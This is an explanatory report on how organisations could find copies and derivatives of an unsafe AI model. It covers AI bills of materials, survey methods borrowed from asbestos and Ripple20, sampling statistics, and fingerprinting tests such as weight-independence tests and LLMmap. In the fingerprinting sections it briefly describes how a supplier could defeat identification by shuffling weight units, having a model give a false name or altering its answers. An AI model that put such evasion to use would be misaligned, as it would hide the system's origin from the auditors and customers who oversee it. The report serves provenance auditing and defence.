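SPDX 3.0 describes a model as an "AI package", with fields for its type, training, limitations and safety risks. It records origins as relationships between components, so a supplier can state that one model is a "descendantOf" another or was "trainedOn" a particular dataset.

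So both formats have a place for the name Tern-8B, but neither requires suppliers to include it. CISA's July guidance doesn't require it either, because it covers AI software but adds no fields for it. Two of the guidance's general rules could also leave the hospital without an answer.

The first rule lets an SBOM omit files that are not code, and a weights file is a list of numbers. A supplier could therefore follow the guidance and leave discharge-writer off the list. Yet CISA also wants customers to be able to conclude that if a faulty component is not on the list, the flaw does not affect them. That inference works for libraries, but an owner looking for a model could wrongly conclude that the software does not contain it.

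The second problem is that CISA counts one component as dependent on another only if it needs the other to operate. Because discharge-writer runs without a copy of Tern-8B, Tern-8B is its ancestor but not its dependency. If the supplier had instead fine-tuned Tern-8B with LoRA and shipped the additional weights as a separate file, LetterWell would need Tern-8B to run, and Tern-8B would count as a dependency.

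### The G7's seven clusters

Two months earlier, CISA and its counterparts had published separate guidance that deals with both problems. *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, lists 50 elements in seven clusters for suppliers to use along with the general ones.

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The SBOM's author, date, tool and signature, and which components include or derive from others |
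| System level properties | 9 | The AI system as a whole: its parts, producer, version, data flows and intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, identifier, version, producer, hash, training, licence and description |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Each dataset's content, origin, hash, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Protections, certifications, security contacts and known vulnerabilities |
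| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures such as uptime |

A hospital checking whether it runs a descendant of Tern-8B would need only a few of these. The model identifier and hash would reveal exact copies. The G7's guidance explicitly suggests hashing the weights, which CISA's general guidance does not. The "SBOM dependency relationship" would reveal derivatives, because the G7 extends it to components "largely derived" from others. The "model description" should include the model's lineage, such as the models its makers used for fine-tuning or distillation. "Dataset provenance" should explain how the makers created any synthetic training data, which could reveal a teacher model that the lineage leaves out.

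Lineage is the most direct answer, but it doesn't have its own element. It is part of the model description, along with capabilities and known limitations, so a supplier could describe only the intended use and never mention the parent model. If the supplier does mention the parent in prose, the hospital's search program may not find it. The dependency relationship is a better place to record the parent because it links two identified components. However, it is debatable whether "largely derived" covers a model that was trained on another's outputs but shares none of its weights.

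A dependable record would give each parent's identifier and hash, the method of derivation, and a link to the parent's own record. The link matters because LetterWell's supplier may know that LetterWell was built from Tern-8B but not what Tern-8B was built from.

The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that the G7 guidance is voluntary, though it could help companies meet some of their obligations under the EU's AI Act. In *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Friedman and Leiserson argue that a voluntary minimum is hard to use as a baseline, and that some elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently.

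Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs for years, and the memo proposes something closer to the short list that this work produced. The proposal has 21 fields for officials to consider, including model lineage. Friedman and Leiserson call lineage critical for tracing newly discovered risks, but warn that it may be hard to document precisely after extensive retraining or merging.

### How complete AIBOMs are

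In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman tested how much of an AIBOM a program can fill in from public information. They collected records of 2.94 million models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran a free generator from OWASP, a software security non-profit, on each one. The generator reads the model's public page, writes a CycloneDX file and scores it out of 100. They did not fill any gaps by hand.

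The generator divides the fields into five categories, finds the share of fields present in each, and multiplies that share by the category's weight.

| Category | Maximum points | Average share present |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% |
| Basic facts about the component | 20 | 81.8% |
| Model card | 30 | 19.5% |
| External references | 10 | 68% |

These averages add up to about 57 points. The generator then deducts between 5% and about 25% if enough critical or important fields are missing, which lowered the mean to 54.3. All models scored between 46.6 and 68.7.

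Every model received the full 20 points for required fields, regardless of its documentation, because the generator supplies those fields itself. They are the name and version of the file format, and the AIBOM's own serial number and version. Other fields were present but nearly useless. Almost every AIBOM had a description of the model, but only 211 of the 97,940 had one with more than placeholder text.

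The model-card results are low partly because developers wrote little. Of the AIBOMs, 39.4% named a training dataset, 16.7% listed technical limitations and 9.8% included a safety risk assessment. But seven model-card fields, including intended use and information about training, were missing from every AIBOM. Many developers on Hugging Face do describe intended uses, so the complete absence of that field suggests that the generator failed to extract it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction methods may affect which fields appear.

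The score is also a poor guide to whether anyone could trace an unsafe model. The fields that Erfan and colleagues report include neither a parent model nor a hash of the weights, so an AIBOM could score well without either. The 269 models with the top score were mostly from well-known families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Many were compressed copies, and the parent's name matters most for derivatives like these. The *TensorDex* count of models with a declared parent is a better guide to what searchers could trace.

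The study also covers only public models. A supplier like LetterWell's knows which base model it used and could write a much better AIBOM than a program working from a web page. Whether it would do so depends more on its customers and the law than on the generator.

### When two tools list different components

SBOM generators disagree even about ordinary software. In *On the Correctness of Metadata-based SBOM Generation* (2024), Yu and colleagues ran four popular tools on 7,876 open-source projects. The tools produced different lists for the same projects, and all four left out some dependencies. In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026), Radanliev, Santos and colleagues attribute such differences to how the tools read files and work out which version of each dependency a project will install.

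Yu and colleagues also showed that an attacker could exploit these differences to hide a malicious package from the tools. A match is therefore good evidence that a component is present, but the lack of a match is weaker evidence that it is absent.

Models are probably easier to miss than libraries. The tools that Yu and colleagues tested work mainly from manifests, which often leave models out. To find those models' names, a tool would have to read the source code, and even that could fail if the program reads the model's name from a settings file at startup.

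### Lists that go out of date

Critics of SBOMs point out that the lists become outdated as software changes. To address this, CISA says suppliers should issue a new SBOM with every release and a corrected one whenever they find an error. Model entries will probably stay accurate longer than library entries, since developers change models less often.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) helps locate copies of a model only if the model comes with the software. An SBOM for each Chrome release could record that the browser can download Gemini Nano, but not which laptops have downloaded it.

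A program that watches which files the software loads could fill that gap. Radanliev and colleagues built one that records a model's hash and the libraries around it before, during and after a run. They tested it with a cancer-prediction model in a simulated secure research environment, where the operator controls everything that runs. A hospital could run a similar program on its own servers, but it usually could not install one on a supplier's ultrasound machine.

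### Hosted models that change behind the same name

If LetterWell sent doctors' notes to a hosted model, its SBOM could still record this. CycloneDX lists outside services separately from components, with their addresses and the kinds of data sent to them, and the G7's "system data flow" element covers the same information. With such an entry, the hospital would at least know that LetterWell depended on that provider.

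The hospital would not know exactly which model had answered. The provider can replace the weights while keeping the model's name and address, and neither the hospital nor LetterWell's supplier can compute a hash of a file they don't have. CISA tells SBOM authors to mark such a hash as unknown. It also accepts that cloud software changes very often, and that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm suppliers and customers. It suggests that customers could instead fetch a snapshot of the current SBOM when they need one.

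Identifying the model that wrote a discharge letter in March requires more than a snapshot of today's model. The provider would have to label each response with the exact model version and keep a dated record of what each version was. The provider can stop a faulty hosted model without the customers' help, so customers would need this history mainly to decide which past outputs to check.

Some systems also assemble themselves as they run. An AI agent may pick its own tools, consult outside data and start other agents that disappear when their task is done. Friedman and Leiserson concede that an AIBOM shows what a system is built from but cannot fully capture its state at a given moment. To help with a search for an unsafe model, the supplier could list every model an agent is allowed to call, though the list would include some it never calls.

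### Signed AIBOMs

A customer reading an AIBOM has to trust whoever wrote it. A digital signature shows who signed the list and that nobody has altered it since, but a supplier can sign a false list. Several research groups have therefore tried to produce the record during training, so that it doesn't depend on the developer's honesty.

In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a training platform to which a developer uploads a base model, a dataset and the training settings. The platform trains the model without letting the developer interfere, hashes all the inputs and outputs, and signs the resulting AI bill of materials (AIBOM). Anyone with the platform's public key can later check whether a model file is the one recorded.

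Writing the AIBOM took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes, so computing time is no reason to avoid it. The bigger drawback is lost flexibility, because developers cannot run their own code and the prototype handles only simple classification and prediction tasks on tables and images. LetterWell's supplier could not have used the prototype to fine-tune a language model.

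The platform also would not detect that a valid-looking dataset had been poisoned. It does not yet link AIBOMs into a family tree, although Vandendriessche and colleagues plan to add this. It already has the necessary information, since it could match one model's output hash with the hash of another model's starting file.

The signatures in *TAIBOM* also cover the training data and can be used later to check a running system. *TAIBOM* argues that SPDX and CycloneDX can hold hashes but do not prove that particular weights came from particular data and code. Other schemes use special hardware to certify the training, which would give developers more freedom but ties the record to certain chips.

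All these schemes depend on developers choosing to use them. Someone who downloads Tern-8B and fine-tunes it can publish the result without any record. Signed AIBOMs could clear many models whose parents are known, but they would not expose a model whose maker wanted to hide its parent. They would be most useful if buyers treated unsigned models as suspect.

### Why a supplier would disclose a model's parents

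Suppliers pay to produce an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), while most of the benefit goes to customers. The largest AI companies often treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so customers often cannot learn the origins of the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson think AIBOMs should still include fields for this information, with every gap marked as a known unknown.

Marking gaps in a bill of materials would help in a search. If Tern-8B proved unsafe, the hospital could start with products whose records list it as a parent, then question the suppliers that had written "withheld" or "unknown". A supplier could answer without revealing a model's whole ancestry by certifying that the model has no connection to Tern-8B. US government contractors already have to certify that they do not use hardware from three named Chinese companies.

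Friedman and Leiserson see two ways to get more disclosure. Industry and government could first agree on what an AIBOM must contain, so that toolmakers know what to build. But they warn that without customer demand, this could drag on as an academic exercise. Alternatively, governments and large buyers could require AIBOMs straight away. Each might then ask for something different, and suppliers facing many incompatible forms would have good reason to oppose AIBOMs altogether.

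A milder rule would require suppliers to keep an internal inventory and use it to answer questions. The payment card industry already requires companies to keep an inventory of their custom software and its third-party components. Keeping the inventory internal would protect trade secrets, and the rule could start at once. But customers would have to take the supplier's word that the inventory existed and was good enough. A hospital with hundreds of suppliers would also have to write to all of them each time researchers found another unsafe model, and it would get no reply from any that had gone out of business.

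Friedman and Leiserson therefore want internal inventories first and shared AIBOMs later, on a fixed timetable. Their model legislation gives officials 540 days to settle the required fields and another 180 to start requiring AIBOMs in government contracts. Starting with inventories is reasonable because an AIBOM is built from an inventory. The first contracts requiring AIBOMs would come about two years after the law was enacted, and products bought before then might have no AIBOM.

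### Systems that never had a list

The hardest objection to answer is that old systems may have no record from when they were installed. Their suppliers may have closed or lost track of which model they used. However, CISA allows someone other than the producer to write an SBOM, and analysis tools can infer the likely components of a finished program.

This may reveal that a product contains AI but not which model, as with the Android apps that Liu and colleagues took apart. A hospital that examined LetterWell this way might find a large weights file and the library that loads it, without learning that the weights came from Tern-8B. If the manufacturer of a ten-year-old scanner has locked its firmware, the hospital might have to list the AI model's name as "unknown".

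## Surveys of systems that have no record

If a hospital has no record of the models inside its older software and machines, someone has to search for them. British asbestos surveyors follow a method from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. HSE's *Asbestos* (2012, HSG264) covers the survey from the first review of paperwork to the finished register. Most of the steps have an equivalent for software, though some work much less well there.

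### The British asbestos survey

Before inspecting a building, an asbestos surveyor collects its plans, earlier surveys and records of past refurbishment, then decides where to look and how many samples to take. Much of this information comes from the duty holder, the person or body legally responsible for finding and managing the asbestos. The records rarely show where all of it is. Builders in the 1960s and 1970s, for example, packed gaps around windows and columns with offcuts of asbestos board, and nobody marked these on a plan.

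Most buildings in normal use need a management survey, which covers the places that occupants or maintenance workers might disturb. The surveyor looks above false ceilings, under floor coverings and inside ducts and lift shafts, using tools no more destructive than a screwdriver or chisel.

Before refurbishment or demolition, surveyors search much more intrusively, lifting floors and breaking through walls, normally after everyone has moved out. British law requires owners to remove asbestos, as far as is reasonably practicable, before major refurbishment or demolition, so surveyors aim to find all the asbestos in the affected area.

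In both surveys, the surveyor cuts small pieces from suspect materials and sends them to a laboratory. One or two samples are usually enough for factory-made boards, which have the same composition throughout. Workers often mixed pipe insulation by hand from whatever was available, so HSE suggests a sample for every three metres of pipe, or every six on long runs. If the laboratory finds asbestos, the surveyor can assume that similar material used in the same way elsewhere in the building contains it too.

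The results have three grades of evidence:

- **Identified:** a laboratory has found asbestos in a sample.
- **Strongly presumed:** the material looks like an asbestos product, or manufacturers commonly put asbestos in that product at the time.
- **Presumed:** nobody has enough evidence to rule asbestos out.

Surveyors must also presume that any area they could not reach contains asbestos, unless there is strong evidence that it does not. If nobody can find the key to a plant room, the room goes on the register, and maintenance workers should not drill into its walls until somebody has checked them. An incomplete survey is therefore still safe to use if it lists the areas the surveyor did not inspect. But HSE advises against presuming more than necessary, because this delays building work and can lead owners to pay to have harmless material removed as asbestos waste.

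Landlords with thousands of similar houses can survey a sample for asbestos instead of every house. They group the houses by age and design, rule out those built in 2000 or later, and survey some houses in each remaining group until the results are consistent. They then manage every unsurveyed house as if it might contain any of the asbestos materials found in its group.

### Scores and the register

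In a management survey, the surveyor also scores each material for how easily it would release fibres if someone disturbed it. The score is the sum of four factors.

| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Product type | 1: asbestos bound into cement, plastic or vinyl | 3: loose asbestos, sprayed coatings, pipe insulation |
| Damage | 0: none visible | 3: heavy damage or visible debris |
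| Surface treatment | 0: composite materials such as vinyl tiles | 3: unsealed insulation or sprayed coating |
| Asbestos type | 1: chrysotile | 3: crocidolite |

A total of 10 or more means a high potential to release fibres, 7 to 9 medium, 5 to 6 low, and 4 or less very low. For example, sealed pipe insulation in good condition that contains crocidolite scores 3 + 0 + 2 + 3 = 8, which is medium. If the surveyor has only presumed that a material contains asbestos, it normally gets the full 3 points for asbestos type.

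Before deciding what to deal with first, the duty holder supplements the score with a second assessment of who uses the area and how often maintenance workers are likely to disturb the material. Badly damaged insulation in a room that nobody enters may be less urgent than a slightly damaged panel in a busy corridor.

All of this goes into the asbestos register, which lists each material's location, amount and condition, and whether the surveyor identified or presumed it. The duty holder updates the register whenever someone removes asbestos, takes new samples or finds that a material's condition has changed. Anyone planning work on the building, even drilling a single hole, should check the register first. HSE's *A comprehensive guide to Managing Asbestos in premises* (2002) also recommends reviewing the wider management plan about every six months.

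### How often surveys miss asbestos

There is no reliable figure for how much asbestos British surveys miss. HSE acknowledges that surveyors sometimes overlook obvious materials, and that even a demolition survey with complete access may not find everything. Demolition itself then exposes the rest. Laboratories can also miss asbestos, especially the very fine fibres in some floor tiles and textured paints.

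HSE recommends that surveying firms have a second surveyor recheck about 5% of their surveys. Firms that do this must have useful data on missed asbestos. But HSE had very little evidence about the quality of surveyors' work when it considered stricter rules for them, according to its *Legislative and guidance proposals for the Control of Asbestos Regulations 2012* (2025). It commissioned a small comparison of survey reports, which found that accredited firms tended to do better but that accreditation did not guarantee a good survey.

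About 180 surveying organisations in Britain have accreditation. HSE estimates that another 3,600 surveyors work without it, but this is little more than a guess, which assumes 20 unaccredited surveyors for each accredited organisation. Making accreditation compulsory would cost an estimated £865 million over ten years, though the true figure could be several times higher or lower. In November 2026, HSE decided to keep recommending accreditation without requiring it, and to write better guidance for the people who commission surveys.

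The United States has stricter rules for schools. Under the Asbestos Hazard Emergency Response Act (AHERA) of 1986, accredited inspectors must inspect school buildings and reinspect known or presumed asbestos every three years. School staff also check its condition every six months. An inspector can rule out asbestos in a sprayed ceiling only if every sample tests negative, and must take at least three samples for a ceiling of up to 1,000 square feet, five for one of up to 5,000, and seven for a larger one.

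HSE sometimes suggests more samples than AHERA requires. For a sprayed ceiling of 500 square metres (about 5,400 square feet), AHERA requires an American inspector to take seven samples. HSE's suggestion of one sample for every 25 to 30 square metres would mean taking 17 to 20.

A strict law also does not guarantee that anyone checks whether schools follow it. In 2018 the EPA's inspector general reported that the agency was responsible for AHERA compliance inspections in most states, but did only 13% of all the inspections carried out between 2011 and 2015. The few states that ran their own programmes did the rest.

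In its 2002 guide to asbestos surveys, HSE warned that "a bad survey is worse than not carrying out a survey". Owners have to presume that asbestos could be anywhere until a survey is done, but a bad survey may lead them to let an electrician drill into it. A careless search for unsafe models would create the same false confidence.

### The same steps for software and devices

| Asbestos survey | Equivalent for AI models | Main weakness |
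|---|---|---|
| Desk study | Purchase records, contracts and supplier questionnaires | Suppliers may not know which model they use, or may not reply |
| Management survey | Scans of files and network traffic | Scans cannot see inside locked devices or suppliers' servers |
| Presumption by age and material | Presumption by date and function | An update can add a new model to an old product |
| Laboratory analysis | An identification test | The result may be less certain |
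| Survey before refurbishment | Inspection when someone next opens the system for maintenance | The owner may have no right or means to open it |

Suppose the hospital is looking for Tern-8B, the unsafe open-weight model from the earlier example. A product would count as presumed if it drafts text, it came out after Tern-8B, and its supplier has not answered the hospital's questions. It would become strongly presumed if a scan found a weights file of the right size and structure, or if another hospital had found Tern-8B in the same version. The hospital would need a matching hash or a reliable identification test to classify it as identified.

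British surveyors can usually rule out asbestos in buildings put up after the 1999 ban. The hospital could instead rule out Tern-8B in old software, since a program last updated before the model's release cannot contain it. Newer products would remain suspect, even if they came out years after the warning, because people could still be copying the weights.

Storage can also rule out some devices. If Tern-8B has 8 billion weights, they would take up about 4 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits each, so an infusion pump with half a gigabyte of storage could not hold them. The pump could still hold a much smaller model trained on Tern-8B's outputs, or send requests to a copy on a server.

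Software is in one respect easier to survey than housing, where decades of repairs can leave two houses of the same design with different materials. Copies of the same software version normally contain the same files, so one confirmed result can cover thousands of machines. The exception is software that downloads its model separately, as Chrome does.

Presumption is much harder to apply to models. An owner can presume that a ceiling contains asbestos, put it on the register and leave it alone until somebody needs to drill into it, but a model is active every time someone uses the product. Presuming that discharge-letter software is unsafe achieves nothing unless the hospital restricts what the software can do, has someone check its output, or stops using it. Doing this for hundreds of products could be so disruptive that the hospital would be tempted to clear them on weak evidence.

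A register of models would also go out of date faster than an asbestos register, because an automatic update can put a new model on every laptop in the hospital overnight. The hospital would need to repeat its scans after each update rather than rely on regular inspections.

The intrusive survey depends on someone opening the system. Builders have to open a wall to refurbish it, but a hospital may use a scanner for ten years without seeing its software. The manufacturer's engineers have access when they service the scanner, so the hospital's maintenance contract could require them to record which models they find. Until they do, the hospital could keep the scanner on the register as presumed.

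### Ripple20: tracing a library under seven other names

In 2020, security researchers had to carry out a similar search for a software library that lets small devices send and receive data. The American company Treck had sold it since 1997, according to Forescout's *Project Memoria lookback report*, and manufacturers had put it in printers, infusion pumps and industrial controllers. Researchers at the security firm JSOF found 19 flaws in it, which they named Ripple20, and estimated that hundreds of millions of devices contained the library.

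Treck had a corrected version ready by the end of March 2020, but finding the affected devices was much harder. Treck could not share its customer list, partly because of confidentiality agreements, according to JSOF's *19 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Amplified by the Supply Chain*. The list would have been incomplete anyway, because many affected manufacturers "were clients of a company that was a client of Treck", as JSOF's chief executive told SC Media in *Ripple20 bugs in scores of IoT devices reveal 3rd party code dangers*.

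The library also had at least seven other names, listed in CISA's *Treck TCP/IP Stack (Update I)*. One of them, Kasago, came from a Japanese company that worked with Treck in the 1990s and then sold its own branch of the library in Asia. When the company stopped replying to JSOF's emails, Japan's national cybersecurity response team had to take over contacting it. Other buyers had edited the code until it was hard to recognise.

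The researchers searched public information for companies that used the library, and national cybersecurity agencies sent warnings to long lists of manufacturers. JSOF also worked out how the library's network traffic differed from that of other software. Two security companies, Forescout and CyberMDX, then looked for that traffic on their customers' networks and found more affected devices. JSOF wrote a program that other organisations could use to look for affected devices, but warned that it would not find them all.

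Manufacturers responded unevenly to questionnaires and public warnings. In a wider study of network libraries, Forescout identified 422 manufacturers whose devices could be vulnerable, but only 81 had issued advisories, SecurityWeek reported. In October 2020, JSOF listed the Japanese manufacturer IDEC as possibly affected by Ripple20, but CISA didn't add IDEC to its Ripple20 advisory until September 2024. A hospital that took those four years of silence to mean IDEC's products were unaffected could have wrongly cleared them.

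Some buyers now ask suppliers about vulnerable software before purchasing. The University of Washington, for example, advises its staff to have suppliers confirm that new equipment contains nothing from a list of vulnerable network libraries. This is easier than asking later, because the supplier still wants the sale.

Finding the library did not prove that a device was dangerous. In *False Alarms and Close Calls*, Critchley and Latonick (2020) ran 20 copies of device firmware from five manufacturers in a simulator and sent each one the malicious data that JSOF had used. None let an attacker take control through either of the two flaws they mainly investigated, although some crashed or leaked information. They did take over a simulated version of a device that JSOF had already tested, so their method could detect the problem.

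Critchley and Latonick worked for Finite State, a company that sells this kind of firmware analysis. Their 20 copies are also a tiny share of the devices affected. Still, they give a good reason why simpler searches went wrong. Manufacturers often updated the library piece by piece, so one device could contain code from several versions, and the version number in the firmware could be wrong or missing. Critchley and Latonick also found that manufacturers had patched devices that did not need it, and that some of the rushed patches had introduced new flaws.

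A search for Tern-8B could have the same problems, since developers rename models and fine-tuning might remove a fault. If the hospital checked whether a product contained a derivative but not whether the derivative still had the fault, it could replace safe software.

### The US government's lists of its AI uses

A desk study can also fail because people disagree about what to list. Since an executive order of December 2020, most US federal agencies have had to keep an inventory of how they use AI. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Five of the 20 inventories gave complete information for every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, and two included systems the agencies later decided were not AI.

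In February 2024, GAO examined the Department of Homeland Security's inventory, which listed two uses of AI for cybersecurity. Officials told the auditors that one was not AI. The department reviewed entries before publishing them but did not check whether they involved AI.

The inventories have grown quickly. GAO found that AI uses listed by 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. The government's combined inventory for 2024 had more than 2,100 entries. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting rather than more AI, but this is hard to tell without an independent search. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to keep updating their inventories every year.

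Even a perfect inventory would be of limited help in finding an unsafe model, because agencies list uses rather than models. One use, such as sorting benefit claims, can involve several models or change models without changing its description. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which made the inventories a legal requirement, also excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors and map navigation, from its definition of an AI system. This keeps the lists manageable but leaves out the products whose owners are least likely to know that they contain a model.

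An inventory of uses is still a sensible place to start, because it identifies the people to ask. An agency could add to each entry the supplier, the model's name and version, and the date when someone last confirmed these details. It could then scan a random sample of its computers and count how many of the models it found were missing from the inventory. GAO's audits mainly checked the entries that agencies had submitted, so they were better suited to finding errors in those entries than uses the agencies had left out.

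### Choosing where to dig in Flint

Opening every system is expensive, so searchers have to decide which to open first. The city of Flint, Michigan, faced this problem after its drinking water became contaminated with lead in 2014. Lead pipes connected many homes to the water main, but the city's records, kept on old index cards and hand-marked maps, were often wrong, so the city had to dig to be sure which homes had them.

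*ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) describes a statistical model that estimated the chance of finding a hazardous pipe at each address. The researchers trained it on the results of earlier digs, the city's records, and facts about each property, such as its age, value and location. They updated the estimates with the results of new digs. They also recommended some cheaper test digs where the model's estimates were uncertain, to collect data that would improve it.

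In 2017, when crews were using the model's estimates, they checked 8,833 homes and replaced pipes at 6,228 of them, or about 70%. The city then hired a new contractor, which stopped using the model and worked through neighbourhoods house by house. By mid-December 2018 it had checked another 10,531 homes and found 1,567 with pipes to replace, or 15%. Alexis Madrigal reported these figures in *The Atlantic* in January 2019.

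The comparison probably exaggerates the model's benefit, though a fall in the hit rate from 70% to 15% is too large to dismiss. Crews had already dug at many of the most promising homes in 2017, so the rate would have fallen somewhat in 2018 whatever method they used. But Madrigal also reported that the new contractor had done little digging in some of the areas where the model predicted the most lead.

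One advantage of digging house by house was that residents learned what their own pipe was made of. A family whose home the model had rated as low-risk would otherwise have had only an estimated probability.

A hospital could use the same approach to find Tern-8B. It would open a first batch of products, record which ones contained the model, and look for patterns by supplier, release date, function and storage size. It would then open the products with the highest estimated risk, plus a few it knew little about. This would work best if suppliers tended to reuse models across their products. A supplier that was hiding the model could undermine the search by making its products look like the low-risk ones.

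Searchers need a random sample to estimate how many unsafe systems remain. A high hit rate does not show this, because they chose to search the places most likely to have unsafe systems.

### What 300 clean systems prove

Suppose an organisation thoroughly inspects 300 of its 100,000 systems, chosen at random, and finds no unsafe model. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the other systems contain none.

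If a proportion *p* of the systems were affected, the chance that one randomly chosen system is clean would be 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 300 are clean would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. When *p* is 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The organisation can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of its 100,000 systems are affected, but that could still be about 1,000 systems.

A quick way to get the same answer is to divide 3 by the number of clean systems. This works only if the sample is random and the inspection never misses an unsafe model. Pushing the limit lower takes many more inspections:

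| To be 95% confident that there are fewer than | Clean systems needed, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 affected systems | About 300 |
| 100 affected systems | About 2,950 |
| 10 affected systems | About 26,000 |
| 1 affected system | 95,000 |

Sampling can therefore show that a problem is not widespread, but showing that no copies remain takes a very large number of inspections. The organisation could avoid most of this work by grouping identical installations. If its 100,000 systems were copies of only 400 software versions, and each version always came with the same model, inspecting one copy of each version would cover them all.

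Imperfect inspections weaken the result. If inspectors recognise only 80% of the unsafe models they examine, the upper estimate after 300 clean results rises from 1,000 affected systems to about 1,240. Locked systems are a bigger problem. If the organisation cannot open 20,000 systems and draws its sample from the other 80,000, the clean results provide no evidence about the locked ones. Under the asbestos rule for inaccessible areas, all 20,000 would go on the register as presumed unsafe.

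## Tests that identify which model a system runs

When a survey finds a suspect product, someone has to test whether it contains the unsafe model. The possible tests depend on what the tester can access. If LetterWell's supplier hands over the model's files, the hospital can examine the weights. If not, it can send the product prompts and study the answers, or watch which servers the product contacts.

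Some tests check whether two models are the same, and others check whether one was derived from the other. A search for Tern-8B needs both kinds, since its derivatives count as unsafe until somebody clears them.

### Tests on the model's files

Comparing hashes is the cheapest test, but it finds only exact copies of a file.

A program can also read a model's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers, from the model's files. Fine-tuning normally leaves the architecture unchanged, but unrelated models often share the same one. For example, *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compares Meta's Llama 2 7B with seven independently trained models that have exactly the same architecture. A matching architecture therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that a model is the one being sought or a fine-tuned version of it.

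Comparing the weights themselves is much more informative. Developers start training a new model from random weights, whereas a fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and usually stays close to them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights.

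Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models are unrelated, the pairs come out in random order, but if one descends from the other, each unit tends to match the unit in the same position. The test calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least this orderly if the models were unrelated.

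Zhu and colleagues tested this on 21 models with Llama 2's architecture, which make 210 pairs, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One model derived from Llama 2, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2.

Someone trying to hide a model's origin could defeat this test by shuffling the model's units, which wouldn't change its answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore made a second version that realigns the units first. This version also works on models of different sizes, and it showed which layers Meta had used from Llama 3.1 8B to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

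Weight comparisons can also work on compressed models. *Training Leaves Traces* tested seven methods on two sets of small models with known ancestry. The changes to the models included fine-tuning, removing 30% of the weights and compressing each weight to eight bits. Three methods that compare weights perfectly separated related pairs from unrelated ones in both sets.

Some older weight comparisons are less reliable. *SELF* (2025) reports that one of them, HuRef, missed some fine-tuned relatives of Llama 2 7B. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found the same weakness and proposes comparing the models' internal computations. This method gave near-perfect similarity for every fine-tuned model tested. Both papers compare their own new methods with existing ones, so the results may somewhat favor the new methods.

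| Change to the original model | Hash | Architecture | Weight comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved in another format | No match | Match | Match |
| Compressed to fewer bits | No match | Match | Usually a match |
| Fine-tuned | No match | Match | Usually a match |
| Some layers removed | No match | No match | Match with the newer methods |
| New model trained on its outputs | No match | Usually no match | Usually no match |

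The last row shows a serious gap. Zhu and colleagues deliberately count a student model as independent of its teacher if the student started from its own random weights. Their test could therefore clear a student that had learned the teacher's harmful behavior.

### Asking the product what it is

Asking a product which model it uses doesn't require the model's files, but the answers are unreliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) reports that, when asked, the open-weight model SOLAR claimed to be GPT-3 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models gave DeepMind's name. This often happens because developers train models on text that other models wrote. A supplier can also instruct a model to give a false name.

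A wrong answer can still be a useful clue if a model gives it consistently. Pasquini and colleagues built LLMmap, a tool that sends a system eight prompts and passes the answers to a small classifier. They chose the prompts from several kinds that tend to distinguish one model from another, including questions about the model's origin, harmful requests and sentences that mix languages.

The researchers trained the LLMmap classifier on 42 model versions, each with 75 combinations of instructions and settings, then tested it with instructions not used in training. That test is relevant to embedded models because an outsider rarely knows what instructions a supplier has added. LLMmap identified the right version 95% of the time with eight prompts and 90% with three. Accuracy fell to 81% for versions that the researchers left out of training and added only to the reference database.

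One of the test's weakest results was for Llama 3 70B, which it sometimes confused with a fine-tuned derivative. A supplier could also interfere with the test by altering the model's answers. When Pasquini and colleagues did this for two kinds of prompt, accuracy fell by more than half, although a tester could recover most of it by switching to other prompts.

A bigger limitation is that LLMmap identifies a derived model's parent less reliably than it recognises a version it already knows. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to name the parents of 22 derived models. LLMmap's first choice was right for five, and the parent was among its top three for 11.

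LLMmap also assumes that the tester can type in any question, but LetterWell might accept only doctors' notes and return only letters. *Invisible Traces* (2025) proposes combining LLMmap's prompts with a second classifier for a product's ordinary output, which could help with products like LetterWell.

### One output-comparison test in full

In 2024, many companies sold access to Meta's Llama models, and customers could not check whether the companies ran the weights Meta had published. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a test for this, which requires a trusted reference copy of the model.

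1. The null hypothesis is that the service and the reference copy produce each possible answer with the same probability.
2. The tester uses 25 prompts, each asking for the continuation of a passage from Wikipedia, and collects an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. That makes 250 answers from the service and 250 from the reference.
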